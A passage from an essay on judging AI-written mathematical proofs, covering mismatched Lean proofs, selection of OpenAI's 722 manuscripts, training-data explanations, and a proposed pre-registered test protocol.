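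Even a perfect Lean check doesn't show where a proof came from, since a copied proof would pass too. The proof it checks may also differ from the one people are reading. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study of an earlier OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution. But someone who traced every step of the paper to an earlier source would have explained a different proof from the one the computer checked.

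The same result led to an appeal to text that no literature search could settle. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. The allegation is specific and could be checked against OpenAI's records, so it passes the first half of the rule. But it can't be used to explain the proof until someone independent has inspected those records.

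The way OpenAI chose the 722 manuscripts also makes them hard to use as a test. The company selected results it considered significant and, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, didn't publish the prompts. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. A model that picks its own problems could pick ones close to proofs in its training data.

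Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, because that is how open science works. Publishing them would also make the second explanation testable. Mathematicians who didn't know which problems the model had solved could rate how close each of the 4,000 was to earlier published work. If success depends on having similar published work to draw on, the solved problems should get clearly higher ratings than unsolved ones of similar difficulty.

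Another remedy is to have someone other than the company choose the problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) does this by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures made by human mathematicians. The FrontierMath Erdős list does something similar, since Bloom finalized it before OpenAI released its manuscripts. Many of the 17 solutions Epoch AI has recorded come from that release, and those solutions are better evidence of what the model can do than the total of 722.

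In December, Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relayed a New Scientist report about another OpenAI proof. Outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, had noticed that it contained the solution to a harder problem than the one OpenAI had set. The problem concerns how large a circuit of simple logic gates must be to carry out certain computations. Specialists would probably have recognised the solution if it had been in print, so the first explanation is unlikely here. The other two remain possible until someone traces where the argument's steps came from.

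### When the explanation covers human proofs too

The third explanation, that the model combined known techniques, is sometimes well supported. Scientific American examined a result by GPT-6 Astra on the soficity problem, which is about whether finite objects can approximate every infinite group in a certain sense. The key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Since we know which papers and which ideas, anyone can check the claim about this proof. As a general account of how models prove things, it is much harder to pin down:

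| Explanation | What it forbids | How to check it | Where it has held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had published the proof | A correct proof of something nobody has proved in print | Search the literature, or use unpublished and open problems | The ten Erdős solutions of October 2025 |
| Someone had published a close variant | Success where no published proof can be adapted in an agreed way | Name the closest proof beforehand and compare the steps | Schwartz's problem |
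| The model combined known techniques | A proof that needs a technique nobody has used | Trace each step to a source | The key step of the soficity result |

The third row is a problem because most human proofs would pass as well. In their statements for First Proof, the contributors describe their own work in similar terms. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov say their main novelty was noticing that a question about probabilities was connected to a known conjecture about sums. They then extended an existing argument and used another mathematician's partial proof of the conjecture. Ted Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński call their example a "remix" of the rational numbers under addition. Jonathan Mattingly says his group needed the right mix of people, because some had the idea for one part of the proof and others knew how to prove the estimates it required.

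These proofs were at most eight pages long, and the statements may be modest. Some human work clearly goes further. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that before Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics. A defender could therefore claim that models combine techniques but never create a framework that other mathematicians go on to use. That claim rules something out, but most human proofs don't create such a framework either, so it would not distinguish the models from most mathematicians. It is also hard to test at present. The First Proof organisers say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI system can produce useful new definitions and frameworks.

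Even when we know the ingredients of a proof, we still have to explain how the model chose them. Scientific American credits the soficity result to superhuman patience in assembling puzzle pieces, and patience has limits that we can estimate. Suppose there are 10,000 known techniques and a model can try a thousand combinations a second. The number of pairs is

C(10,000, 2) ≈ 50 million

which would take about 14 hours. For combinations of five techniques, the number is

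C(10,000, 5) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁷

and trying them all would take some 26 million years. The figures are invented, and real techniques don't come in a numbered list. But if patience is the whole explanation, success should become much rarer as a proof needs more ideas from separate papers. A model that regularly finds proofs with five such ingredients must have some way of telling which ones belong together. Mathematicians would call that insight in a colleague, and a defender who calls it pattern matching in a model should say what the colleague has in addition.

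### A protocol to sign before the test

Psychologists who study animal learning have recommended that opponents design their experiments together, and the same can work here. A defender of pattern matching and a critic could agree on a test of the second explanation like this:

1. **Fix the version.** They write the claim in one sentence, such as "The model proves a new statement only if it can adapt a single published proof." They also agree on what counts as adapting, for example replacing one kind of object with another while keeping the order of the main steps.
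2. **Fix the distance measure.** Mathematicians who won't see the model's answers look for the closest published proof for each problem. They choose 20 problems with a close relative and 20 without, matched by how long the contributors took to solve them.
3. **Write down the expected scores.** The defender might expect the model to solve half of the close problems and 10% of the distant ones. The critic might expect half of both.
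4. **List the permitted rescues.** Either side may remove a problem if someone finds a published solution or a leak within 30 days, provided that the search covers the failures as thoroughly as the successes. They may also remove a problem if the software breaks down. If they have to remove more than five of the 40, they repeat the test.
5. **Sign the design.** They deposit it with a third party before anyone runs the model, and promise to publish the result whatever it is.

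With these expectations, six correct answers to the 20 distant problems would make a good dividing line. If the defender is right about the 10%, the model will get six or more about 1% of the time. If the critic is right, it will get five or fewer about 2% of the time. A score of five or six would be improbable on either view, and both sides would have to admit that their expectations were wrong. They should recalculate the line if they remove any of the distant problems.

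Once the scores are in, someone will probably think of another appeal to the training data that would save the pattern-matching account. Researchers can design the next test to check that appeal, but it can't change the result of this one.
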